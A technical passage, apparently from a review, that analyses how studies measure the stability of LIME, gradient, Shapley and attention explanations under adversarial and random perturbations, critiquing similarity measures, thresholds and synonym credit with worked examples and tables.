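Only the first position matches, so the "Kendall" similarity is 1/6. Three words appear in both lists and nine appear in at least one, so the Jaccard index is 3/9. For the footrule, "eat" and "choking" add 2 each because they move two places, and the three words that disappear add 3 each. The total is 13 out of 18, which gives a similarity of 0.28.

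For rank-biased overlap, the shares of common words in the top one to top six are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 1/2. With $p = 0.5$, the formula gives

$$0.5\,(1 + 0.25 + 0.083 + 0.094 + 0.038 + 0.016) \approx 0.74$$

The paper's printed values use longer lists, so most of them differ:

| Measure | First six words | Printed value |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Footrule | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.72 |
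| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The Jaccard index more than doubles when the list gets longer, because most of the text's other words are still there. Rank-biased overlap hardly changes, because the first six places carry 98% of its weight. A study that reports a Jaccard index therefore needs to give the length of the list.

### From 100% to zero at the same threshold

Burger and colleagues attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT, a small language model, on two datasets. One has short texts labelled for gender bias, averaging 11 words, and the other has descriptions of symptoms labelled with a diagnosis, averaging 29 words. They used nine measures: rank-biased overlap with three values of $p$, and the other three measures both unweighted and weighted by LIME's scores. They attacked a batch of 50 examples for each measure at each of four thresholds, for a total of 1,800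 examples per dataset. They left out a set of long film reviews because attacking those would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at the 50% threshold:

| Measure | Gender bias | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100 | 100 |
| Jaccard | 88 | 98 |
| Footrule | 83 | 92 |
| "Kendall", weighted by LIME's scores | 74 | 72 |
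| Footrule, weighted by LIME's scores | 43 | 60 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 40 | 24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.7$ | 29 | 20 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 7 | 8 |
| Jaccard, weighted by LIME's scores | 0 | 2 |

Every row uses the same network, explanation method and search procedure. An evaluator could report that LIME always failed or that it never failed, depending on which row they chose.

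The smaller differences are less certain. The gender-bias percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 50, but they do correspond to whole numbers out of 42, so 7% would be three successful attacks and 40% would be 17.

According to the paper, "Kendall" and plain Jaccard are too sensitive to be very useful, while rank-biased overlap strikes a good balance. That judgement assumes a similarity of 50% means roughly the same thing on every scale.

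### Equal thresholds ask different questions

As with the heatmap patches, a Jaccard index of 50% means that two thirds of the list stayed. An attacker can reach this threshold by replacing a third of the listed words, even if all the others keep their places and every replacement is a perfect synonym. At this threshold, the Jaccard index mainly measures how many listed words the attacker replaced.

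Rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.5$ tests something else. If the most important word keeps first place, it belongs to every top-$d$ set, so each share in the sum is at least $1/d$. For a long list this gives

$$\mathrm{RBO} \ge \frac{1-p}{p}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is 0.69 for $p = 0.5$. If the word loses first place, the first term is zero and the remaining terms can add up to at most 0.5. No pair of lists can score between 0.5 and 0.69, so thresholds of 50% and 60% both ask only whether the top word has changed. The results fit this exactly, with 40% success at both thresholds on the gender-bias texts and 24% at both on the symptoms.

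With $p = 0.9$, a new top word can leave the score as high as 90%, so the attack has to change much of the list to bring it below 50%. The 7% and the 40% in the table count different events, so they are not conflicting measurements of LIME's stability.

For a reader who looks mainly at the first word, the most useful number in the table is the 40%, the share of texts in which the attack displaced the most important word. That share depends on the attack's search method. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, tried a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a pool of ten altered texts for up to ten generations. On about 20 symptom descriptions, it changed the top word in 50% of cases, compared with 22% for the greedy search, but took about 250% more time per example.

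A stricter threshold also produces worse text. For a patient with headaches, one replacement ("pain" to "agony") satisfied the 60% threshold, but the 30% threshold required seven, and the altered text said the patient "strived" to take "agony relievers". Such edits are easy to notice, so the result no longer meets the definition of a fragile explanation. Even a single replacement that reads naturally can change the meaning, as when the greedy search changed "knees" to "hips" in a description of a rash.

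### Giving credit for synonyms

To stop the measures from penalising harmless edits, Burger and colleagues score each replaced word against its substitute. A function $\mathrm{Syn}(a,b)$ returns 1 for identical words and a lower value for less similar ones, calculated from the angle between their word vectors. The weighted Jaccard index adds up these values:

$$J_W(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathrm{Syn}\big(A_i, M(A_i)\big)}{|A \cup B|}$$

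where $M(A_i)$ is the word in the new list that corresponds to $A_i$. The original word and its substitute still count separately in the denominator, so replacing every word with a perfect synonym gives 0.5 instead of 1. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, suggests subtracting the number of matched pairs from the denominator when this seems inappropriate.

In one of that paper's examples, the attack replaces "worried" with "alarmed", "sick" with "sickly" and "really" with "real". Four of the seven words on the list remain, and the two lists contain ten different words in total, so the Jaccard index is 0.40. Giving credit for synonyms raises it to 0.64.

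Across the gender-bias attacks, the credit changed the success rates at the 50% threshold as follows:

| Measure | Without credit | With credit |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100% | 86% |
| Jaccard | 88% | 0% |
| Footrule | 83% | 2% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 40% | 40% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.7$ | 28% | 14% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 7% | 0% |

Rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.5$ stays at 40% because a displaced top word still counts as displaced, however much credit the words below it receive. The fall in the Jaccard figure confirms that most of the apparent damage came from the replacements themselves.

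The zero is probably too low as an estimate of how often an attack could succeed against the new measure. The searches had used the plain measures and stopped as soon as they crossed the threshold, at an average Jaccard index of 0.46, so a little credit was enough to lift them back over 50%, to an average of 0.61. Burger argues that applying the credit only afterwards understates its effect, since the credit can only raise similarity. But a search guided by the weighted measure would have kept going and preferred substitutes that earn less credit. Repeating the attacks this way would have taken over a month of extra computing.

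The result also depends on how synonyms are identified. Averaged over the four thresholds, giving credit for synonyms based on word vectors cut the Jaccard success rate on gender bias from 54% to 1%. Basing the credit on WordNet, a thesaurus in which two words either are synonyms or aren't, cut it only to 34%. Burger concludes that the choice isn't particularly important, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 1% and 34%. Word vectors give partial credit to words that occur in similar contexts, even if they aren't synonyms, and could well treat "knees" and "hips" as close.

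Another reason the footrule fell to 2% is that the weighted version divides the distance a replaced word moves by $\mathrm{Syn}(a,b)$. If the substitute takes the same place, that distance remains zero after the division, even when the two words have little in common. In the heartburn example, "puked" takes third place from "vomit", and the replacement's contribution to the footrule distance drops from 3 to 0. An unrelated word with a small positive similarity would have the same effect. On gender bias, the average footrule similarity was 0.79 with WordNet and 0.61 with word vectors, even though WordNet gave less credit under the Jaccard index, so the weighted footrule evidently doesn't measure synonymy alone.

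### Lists that change without an attack

In 2023, before running any attacks, Burger and colleagues measured how much LIME's explanations of the same text vary. They varied the number of samples between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with one made using the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for the gender-bias texts, 84% for the symptoms and 71.5% for the film reviews.

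They also counted how many of the top words stayed at the top when LIME ran again on unchanged text, when the program replaced random words, and when it ran the attack. For DistilBERT:

| Texts | Top words compared | LIME run again | Random replacements | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| Gender bias | 2 | 89% | 72% | 71% |

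On the film reviews, LIME lost 17 percentage points when rerun on unchanged text and 25 under attack, so about two thirds of the loss would have occurred without the attack. On the gender-bias texts, the attack caused a far larger loss than a rerun, but random replacements caused almost as large a loss as the attack. However, the random replacements changed the meaning more, and the attack was trying to lower rank-biased overlap, not the share in this table.

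Burger and colleagues attribute the nearly 100% success rate for "Kendall" in the 2025 experiment to LIME's own instability. This is plausible, because words near the bottom of the list have almost equal weights and a single swap changes two positions. They could have tested this by rerunning LIME on the original texts and counting how often the similarity fell below 50%, but their results don't include a second run.

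This randomness can also make an attack look more effective than it is. The search runs LIME on many candidate texts and keeps the one with the lowest similarity, which may be low partly because of an unlucky sample. Suppose that similarity scores from repeated runs on unchanged text are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 100 such runs would typically score about 0.69. Unless the program uses the same random deletions throughout, an attack that tries 100 substitutes with no real effect could therefore appear to lower similarity from 0.82 to about 0.69.

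### Running the explainer again on the original text

Other researchers now use repeated runs as a separate test. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines the consistency of LIME on an image as the average Spearman correlation between all pairs of runs that differ only in their random samples. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports average Jaccard indices of 0.79 and 0.87, in two settings, for the words or fields that standard LIME selected on repeated runs.

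Shapley values have the same problem as LIME. They average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, and programs estimate them by sampling. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses them to explain BERT text classifiers on 500 texts, with five random seeds. The correlation between word rankings from different seeds was low, especially for long texts.

An attack study could use such runs to set a separate threshold for each measure. An evaluator could run LIME 50 times on each original text, calculate the similarity between runs, and set the threshold so that only 5% of unattacked pairs fall below it. "Kendall" and rank-biased overlap would then have the same false-alarm rate, which would deal with both objections to the 2025 comparison. The evaluator would also have to score each finished attack again with fresh samples, so that a chance result during the search doesn't count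 as a success.

Repeated runs also reveal which parts of the list are worth attacking. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explainer 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution $p_i$ of each feature's score. They measure how far two distributions are apart by

$$d(p_i, p_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i, p_j)}{\int \max(p_i, p_j)}$$

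which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features for which every pair is at least a set distance apart. They use 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, this requires the means to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

In the heartburn example, "heartburn" leads "eat" by 1.18, so its first place is secure if the standard deviation is below 0.44. "Feel" leads "lot" by only 0.02, so their order is secure only if the standard deviation is below 0.0075. If LIME's scores vary more than that, the order of these last two words was unreliable before the attack, and reversing it is not evidence that the attack had an effect.

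Conti and colleagues tested only tabular data, so the method's behaviour on long lists of words is unknown. On their four datasets, LIME was generally less stable than SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They also found that results from only a few runs can be misleading. On one dataset, five runs made the features look further apart than they were.

A second control would replace words at random without searching. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, did this with an explainer that deletes one word at a time, so it involves no sampling. Random synonyms changed the top word in only about 3% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa. That is far below the 40% in the attack on DistilBERT, but the texts, networks and explainers all differ. In a separate test on BERT with several kinds of edit, the top word changed in 74% of cases under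 LIME and 59% under the deletion method. Without repeated runs on the original texts, nobody can tell how much of the 40% came from the attacker's choice of words and how much from LIME's random samples. Fifty such runs per text would take no more computation than trying five substitutes for each of ten words.

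## Whether the network, the explanation method or the test is at fault

LIME samples at random, so it can produce two different lists of words for the same text, and the method must be responsible for that difference. A gradient map involves no chance, so if it changes between two images, the network's gradient has changed. Ghorbani and colleagues draw a bend in the decision boundary where the gradient turns, and a map that didn't turn with it would be wrong. They call the interpretation of a network "fragile", and that interpretation depends on both the network and the method, so a method that works as intended can still produce a fragile explanation.

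### What it takes to blame the method

For the earlier function $S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5) + x_2$, with $x_2$ held at 0.5, moving $x_1$ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises its share of the gradient map from 0 to 67%. Integrated gradients with a reference of (0, 0) give $x_1$ no importance before the move and 4% after it, because $x_1$ contributes only 0.02 to the final score of 0.52. All four maps are correct. The gradient maps change abruptly because they measure the function's slopes, whereas integrated gradients measure each input's contribution to the score relative to the reference, which changes little here.

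To show that the explanation method is at fault, an evaluator has to specify what the map should describe, then show that the map changed while what it describes did not. If the map should show which pixels the prediction depends on, the evaluator could replace the same pixels in the original and perturbed images and compare how far the score falls. If the falls match but the maps don't, at least one map is wrong. Heo and colleagues ran a similar check on a retrained network and found that the old explanations still predicted its behaviour better than the new ones. If a study reports only the change in the map, readers can't tell whether the method is faulty or the network really does rely on different pixels after the perturbation.

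### Comparing images with similar scores

Kiourti and colleagues want a test of the method that doesn't depend on how well someone trained the network. They count an image $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the score of the predicted label before the softmax. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the original explanation $g(x)$ and the explanations of similar images:

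$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|_2\big]$$

A lower value means a more stable explanation.

Random noise is a poor source of similar images because the network misclassifies many of the noisy copies. In their earlier example, raising the limit on the noise from 0.05 to 0.06 increased the misclassified share from about half to 85%. They instead train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the image under study, so the generator learns to make close variants of it. Two further terms in its training loss control the score and preserve the label. Each image needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

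The printed loss does not match the definition. It penalises falls in the score smaller than $\delta$ but not larger ones. With $\delta = 5$, an image whose score is unchanged receives a penalty of 5, but one whose score falls by 8 receives none. However, the plotted scores stay within $\delta$ of the original, so the program may use a different formula.

A limit of 5 is also loose. If the tissue network gives "malignant" a score of 6 and "benign" a score of 0, lowering the "malignant" score by 5 reduces its probability from 99.8% to 73%. Kiourti and colleagues choose a large $\delta$ so that the generator can reach every image that keeps its label. In practice, this makes their condition close to the one they criticise, which requires only an unchanged label.

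### Does a stable ranking mean a correct one?

The main experiment compares a well-trained network with a badly trained one on each of three datasets. The badly trained networks went through the training images only once or twice. Kiourti and colleagues ranked the explanation methods on each network by their own measure and by an older one, mean sensitivity, which compares an image's explanation with those of nearby training images that have the same predicted label. The table gives an example of how the older ranking changed on each dataset:

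| Images | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained | Change in the ranking by mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69% | SmoothGrad rises from second to first |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% | Integrated gradients rise from last to fourth |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% | Guided backpropagation falls from third to last |

With the new measure, the explanation methods ranked in the same order for both networks on every dataset. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that their measure reveals weaknesses in the methods, not in the network.

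The correct order of the methods can differ between networks, although the conclusion assumes that it is the same for all of them. For a linear network, $S = \sum_j w_j x_j$, the gradient is the same at every image, while gradient × input changes with the pixels. For $S = \sum_j \ln x_j$, the gradient is $1/x_j$ and changes with the pixels, while gradient × input equals 1 for every pixel of every image. The gradient is therefore more stable than gradient × input on the first network and less stable on the second, so a measure that ranked them the same way on both networks would be wrong on one.

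The ranking of methods could also be stable simply because some methods typically produce smaller scores than others on every network. The formula compares raw scores, so dividing all of a method's scores by 1,000 would make its explanations appear 1,000 times as robust without changing their pattern. Repeating the experiment with every explanation map scaled to length one would test this.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity by replacing random sets of pixels with a neutral value and checking whether the total importance of each set predicted the fall in the score. SmoothGrad came second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient × input had low robustness and higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Yeh and colleagues' results for SmoothGrad suggest there isn't, although Yeh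 and colleagues used a different measure and smoothed a different kind of map.

Averaging over generated images also hides the worst case. Suppose 990 of 1,000 similar images change a map by 0.05 and the other ten change it by 1.4. The average change is 0.06, which looks very stable, but an attacker needs only one of those ten images. The average is useful to a doctor who worries about ordinary variation between scans, but it can't show that an explanation is safe from attack. An evaluator could instead keep the condition on the score and search for the largest change, much as Dombrowski and colleagues did with their penalty on changed outputs.

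### Six methods on two networks

A fairer way to assign blame is to change one thing at a time. Kamath and colleagues report the data for such a comparison on ImageNet, with six explanation methods, two ResNet-50 networks and three measures. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which uses images perturbed to cause mistakes. The perturbation was random signs in every case. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary network, then for the adversarially trained one:

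| Method | Top-k intersection | Recall, 7 × 7 windows | Recall, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Image × gradient | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.86 |
| GradSHAP | 0.23 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
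| LRP | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.25 → 0.41 | 0.75 → 0.82 |

GradSHAP is a relative of integrated gradients that averages the slopes at random points between the image and a set of references.

On the ordinary network, allowing for short shifts raises every score but doesn't change the order of the six methods. The order changes only when the selected pixels are spread out, where the simple gradient falls from first to fourth and the other five stay in the same order relative to each other. The simple gradient's fall is therefore explained by the rule that keeps the selected pixels apart, not by the tolerance for small shifts.

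That fall is weak evidence against the simple gradient, because the six methods are only 11 percentage points apart on the spread-out measure, compared with 54 on ordinary recall. If the selection used 7 by 7 spacing, unrelated maps would score about 0.74. LRP's 0.75 would then be no better than chance, and the other five methods would all score within a narrow range above that.

The choice of network matters as much as the choice of measure. Adversarial training more than halves the simple gradient's top-k intersection and nearly doubles DeepLIFT's. Any claim that one of these networks has more stable explanations must therefore specify the explanation method, and any claim that the simple gradient is more stable than DeepLIFT must specify the network. Kamath and colleagues write that adversarially trained networks have more robust explanations on small datasets but lose this advantage on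 larger ones. Their ImageNet results fit this claim for the simple gradient and integrated gradients but not for DeepLIFT or LRP.

The measure also affects how large the loss appears. With adversarial training, the simple gradient's intersection falls by 21 percentage points, but its recall with 7 by 7 windows falls by only 6. Noise displaced more top pixels on the second network, but most of the additional ones stayed close to an original top pixel.

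On the adversarially trained network, the results for image × gradient and GradSHAP differ by at most 0.0001 on all three measures, compared with up to 0.13 on the ordinary network. This needs checking, because either the two methods give almost identical maps on the adversarially trained network or the program computed one of them twice.

### Training a network for steadier maps

If the network's curvature causes the fragility, a better-trained network should have steadier maps under the same method. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared seven versions of a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They measured the distance between unit-length gradient maps on 500 images per network, once after an attack and once after random perturbations:

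| Version of the network | Accuracy | Change under attack | Change under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU during training | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
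| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the weights so that small changes to them barely raise the loss. The penalty on large gradients gave the best accuracy but made training take about four times as long. Mehrpanah and colleagues favour the higher learning rate, which gave nearly the same accuracy without extra computation.

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. In the simplest case, with a single weight $\theta$, the loss near a minimum is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $a$ is the curvature, and each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta a$. If $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1 and each step moves the weight further from the minimum, so training can settle only where the curvature is lower. Raising $\eta$ from 0.005 to 0.5, as in the experiment, reduces this limit from 400 to 4.

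That limit applies to curvature with respect to the weights, while an attacker changes the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with a theorem that a network whose outputs respond weakly to changes in its weights also responds weakly to changes in its inputs. This suggests, but does not prove, that the maps become steadier. Lowering the upper limit on curvature doesn't guarantee that the curvature itself falls, and how much a gradient's direction changes depends on the curvature relative to the gradient's length, which may also shrink.

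The experiment is better evidence, but the researchers gave the baseline, a standard network, a low learning rate because several of the alternatives fail to train at higher ones. A practitioner who tuned the learning rate for accuracy would probably not have ended up with the 77% network, so the 0.61 may overstate how fragile explanations of a normally tuned ResNet-50 are.

For four of the seven networks, including the one with the higher learning rate, random noise changed the map more than the attack did. A search for the worst case should change the map at least as much as noise of the same size. The attack's ten steps may have been too short. If each step had a length of 0.01, the attack could move at most a tenth of the permitted radius.

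If the noise stayed within the attack's budget, the larger of the two numbers is the better estimate. The higher learning rate then lowers the figure from 0.61 to 0.15 at best, not to 0.10. This is still a large improvement, but the penalty on large gradients and training with softplus also reach 0.15, so it no longer sets the method apart from them.

### Why a constant map gets a perfect score

The network with the lowest sensitivity in the table has 10% accuracy on ten classes, no better than guessing. Replacing ReLU with softplus after training had destroyed its ability to classify. Mehrpanah and colleagues use this case to argue that a single robustness measure can mislead, and they also rank the networks by accuracy, the computation required and the number of settings to tune.

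The extreme case is an explanation method that returns the same map for every image, such as a bright oval in the centre. It gets a perfect score on sensitivity, and would also count as perfectly stable under top-k intersection, rank correlation, centre displacement and OSR. No measure that only compares explanations before and after a perturbation can detect that the map does not depend on the image.

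Accuracy doesn't reveal an empty explanation either, because the network that the oval is meant to explain could be very accurate. Accuracy reveals a broken network, but detecting an empty explanation requires a test of faithfulness, and none of the additional criteria used by Mehrpanah and colleagues tests that. A constant map isn't always wrong, since the linear network's map is both constant and correct. Only a comparison with the network's behaviour can distinguish that map from the useless oval.

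Comparing the change with the typical distance between maps of unrelated images would also help. Suppose an attack moves a map by 0.10. If the maps of two unrelated photographs are typically 1.0 apart, the explanation has barely changed. If they are typically only 0.12 apart, the attack has changed it almost as much as replacing the photograph would. The comparison would also make the constant map easy to identify, because its distance between unrelated photographs is zero.

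Using more robustness measures does not solve the problem. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used 20 measures, six of them for robustness, to compare 17 explanation methods. Measures of the same property often ranked the methods differently. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and gradient × input, the measures' rankings agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting a method's average rank and the spread of its ranks.

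This guards against picking the one measure that favours a preferred method. But all six robustness measures are based on the change in the explanation, so the constant map would have a perfect average rank with no spread. Klein and colleagues therefore assess faithfulness separately, with 11 other measures. In the same benchmark, SmoothGrad did not substantially improve robustness or faithfulness, which is another reason not to treat its high OSR ranking as a settled fact about the method.

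### Attention maps that highlight nothing

Something close to the constant map occurs in transformers. These networks divide an image into patches, and in each attention layer every patch has a set of weights over all the patches that sum to one. Researchers often use these weights as an explanation, and one method, attention rollout, combines them across the layers.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training that makes gradient maps more stable doesn't reliably do the same for attention maps. On Imagenette, a higher learning rate raised the sensitivity of attention rollout from 0.12 to 0.35. They attribute this to entropy, which is high when a patch spreads its attention weights evenly and low when it concentrates them on a few other patches. If a layer can only produce nearly even weights, an attacker has little room to change them. Higher learning rates let the weights become more concentrated,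 which gives the attacker more room.

The standard network's attention maps had an average entropy of 5.26, against a maximum of 5.27. They were stable largely because they highlighted almost nothing. With the higher learning rate, the entropy fell to 5.03, and the maps became more specific but also easier to change. An evaluator who looked only at sensitivity would prefer the standard network's maps, even though they are less informative.

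The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training reduced the sensitivity of the last layer's raw attention from 0.91 to 0.00, while the sensitivity of attention rollout rose from 0.70 to 0.77, even though both explanations came from the same weights.

To test their account, Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the rule that the attention weights must sum to one. On Imagenette, the higher learning rate then lowered the sensitivity of attention rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. This supports the idea that normalisation matters, but 0.17 is still worse than the 0.12 of the standard network with ordinary attention. For a method that combines attention with gradients, the sensitivity rose from 0.73 to 1.01 even without the rule.

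### How adversarial training can lower one kind of stability

The effect of adversarial training also depends on what the change in the map is compared with. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used two tests on three sets of images. For input-side stability, they added Gaussian noise that kept the label and measured the structural similarity of the maps. Adversarial training improved this on all three datasets. For output-side stability, they used relative output stability (ROS), in which a lower value is better:

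$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the map, $z$ lists the scores of all labels, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. For simple gradients, the results were:

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training | ROS, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 11.03 → 13.12 |
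| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 2.74 → 2.88 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate even when the network's scores hardly change. Their result could also come from the formula for ROS, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the scores. Adversarial training aims to keep the scores steady, which makes the denominator smaller. If the change in the explanation falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the change in the scores falls from 0.3 to 0.1, ROS doubles from 2 to 4 even though the explanation has become more stable.

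The numerator is also a problem because it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original importance, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2. Adversarial training concentrates importance on fewer pixels, which probably leaves more pixels with importance close to zero, where tiny changes produce large ratios. Reporting the changes in the map and in the scores separately would show whether the explanations really became less stable.

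Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness by replacing the most important pixels with noisy values estimated from their neighbours and measuring how far the output fell. A larger fall means a more faithful map. For simple gradients, adversarial training left the result almost unchanged on Fashion-MNIST (0.22 to 0.21), raised it slightly on CIFAR-10 (0.20 to 0.23) and left it at 0.13 on Imagenette. The steadier maps were therefore about as faithful as those from standard training, although the networks they explained were less accurate.

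Viewers may not notice that adversarial training has made a network less accurate. In a study with 65 graduate students, Bhusal and colleagues showed simple gradient maps for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and asked whether each map made the participant trust the network's classification. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones, even though these were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets.
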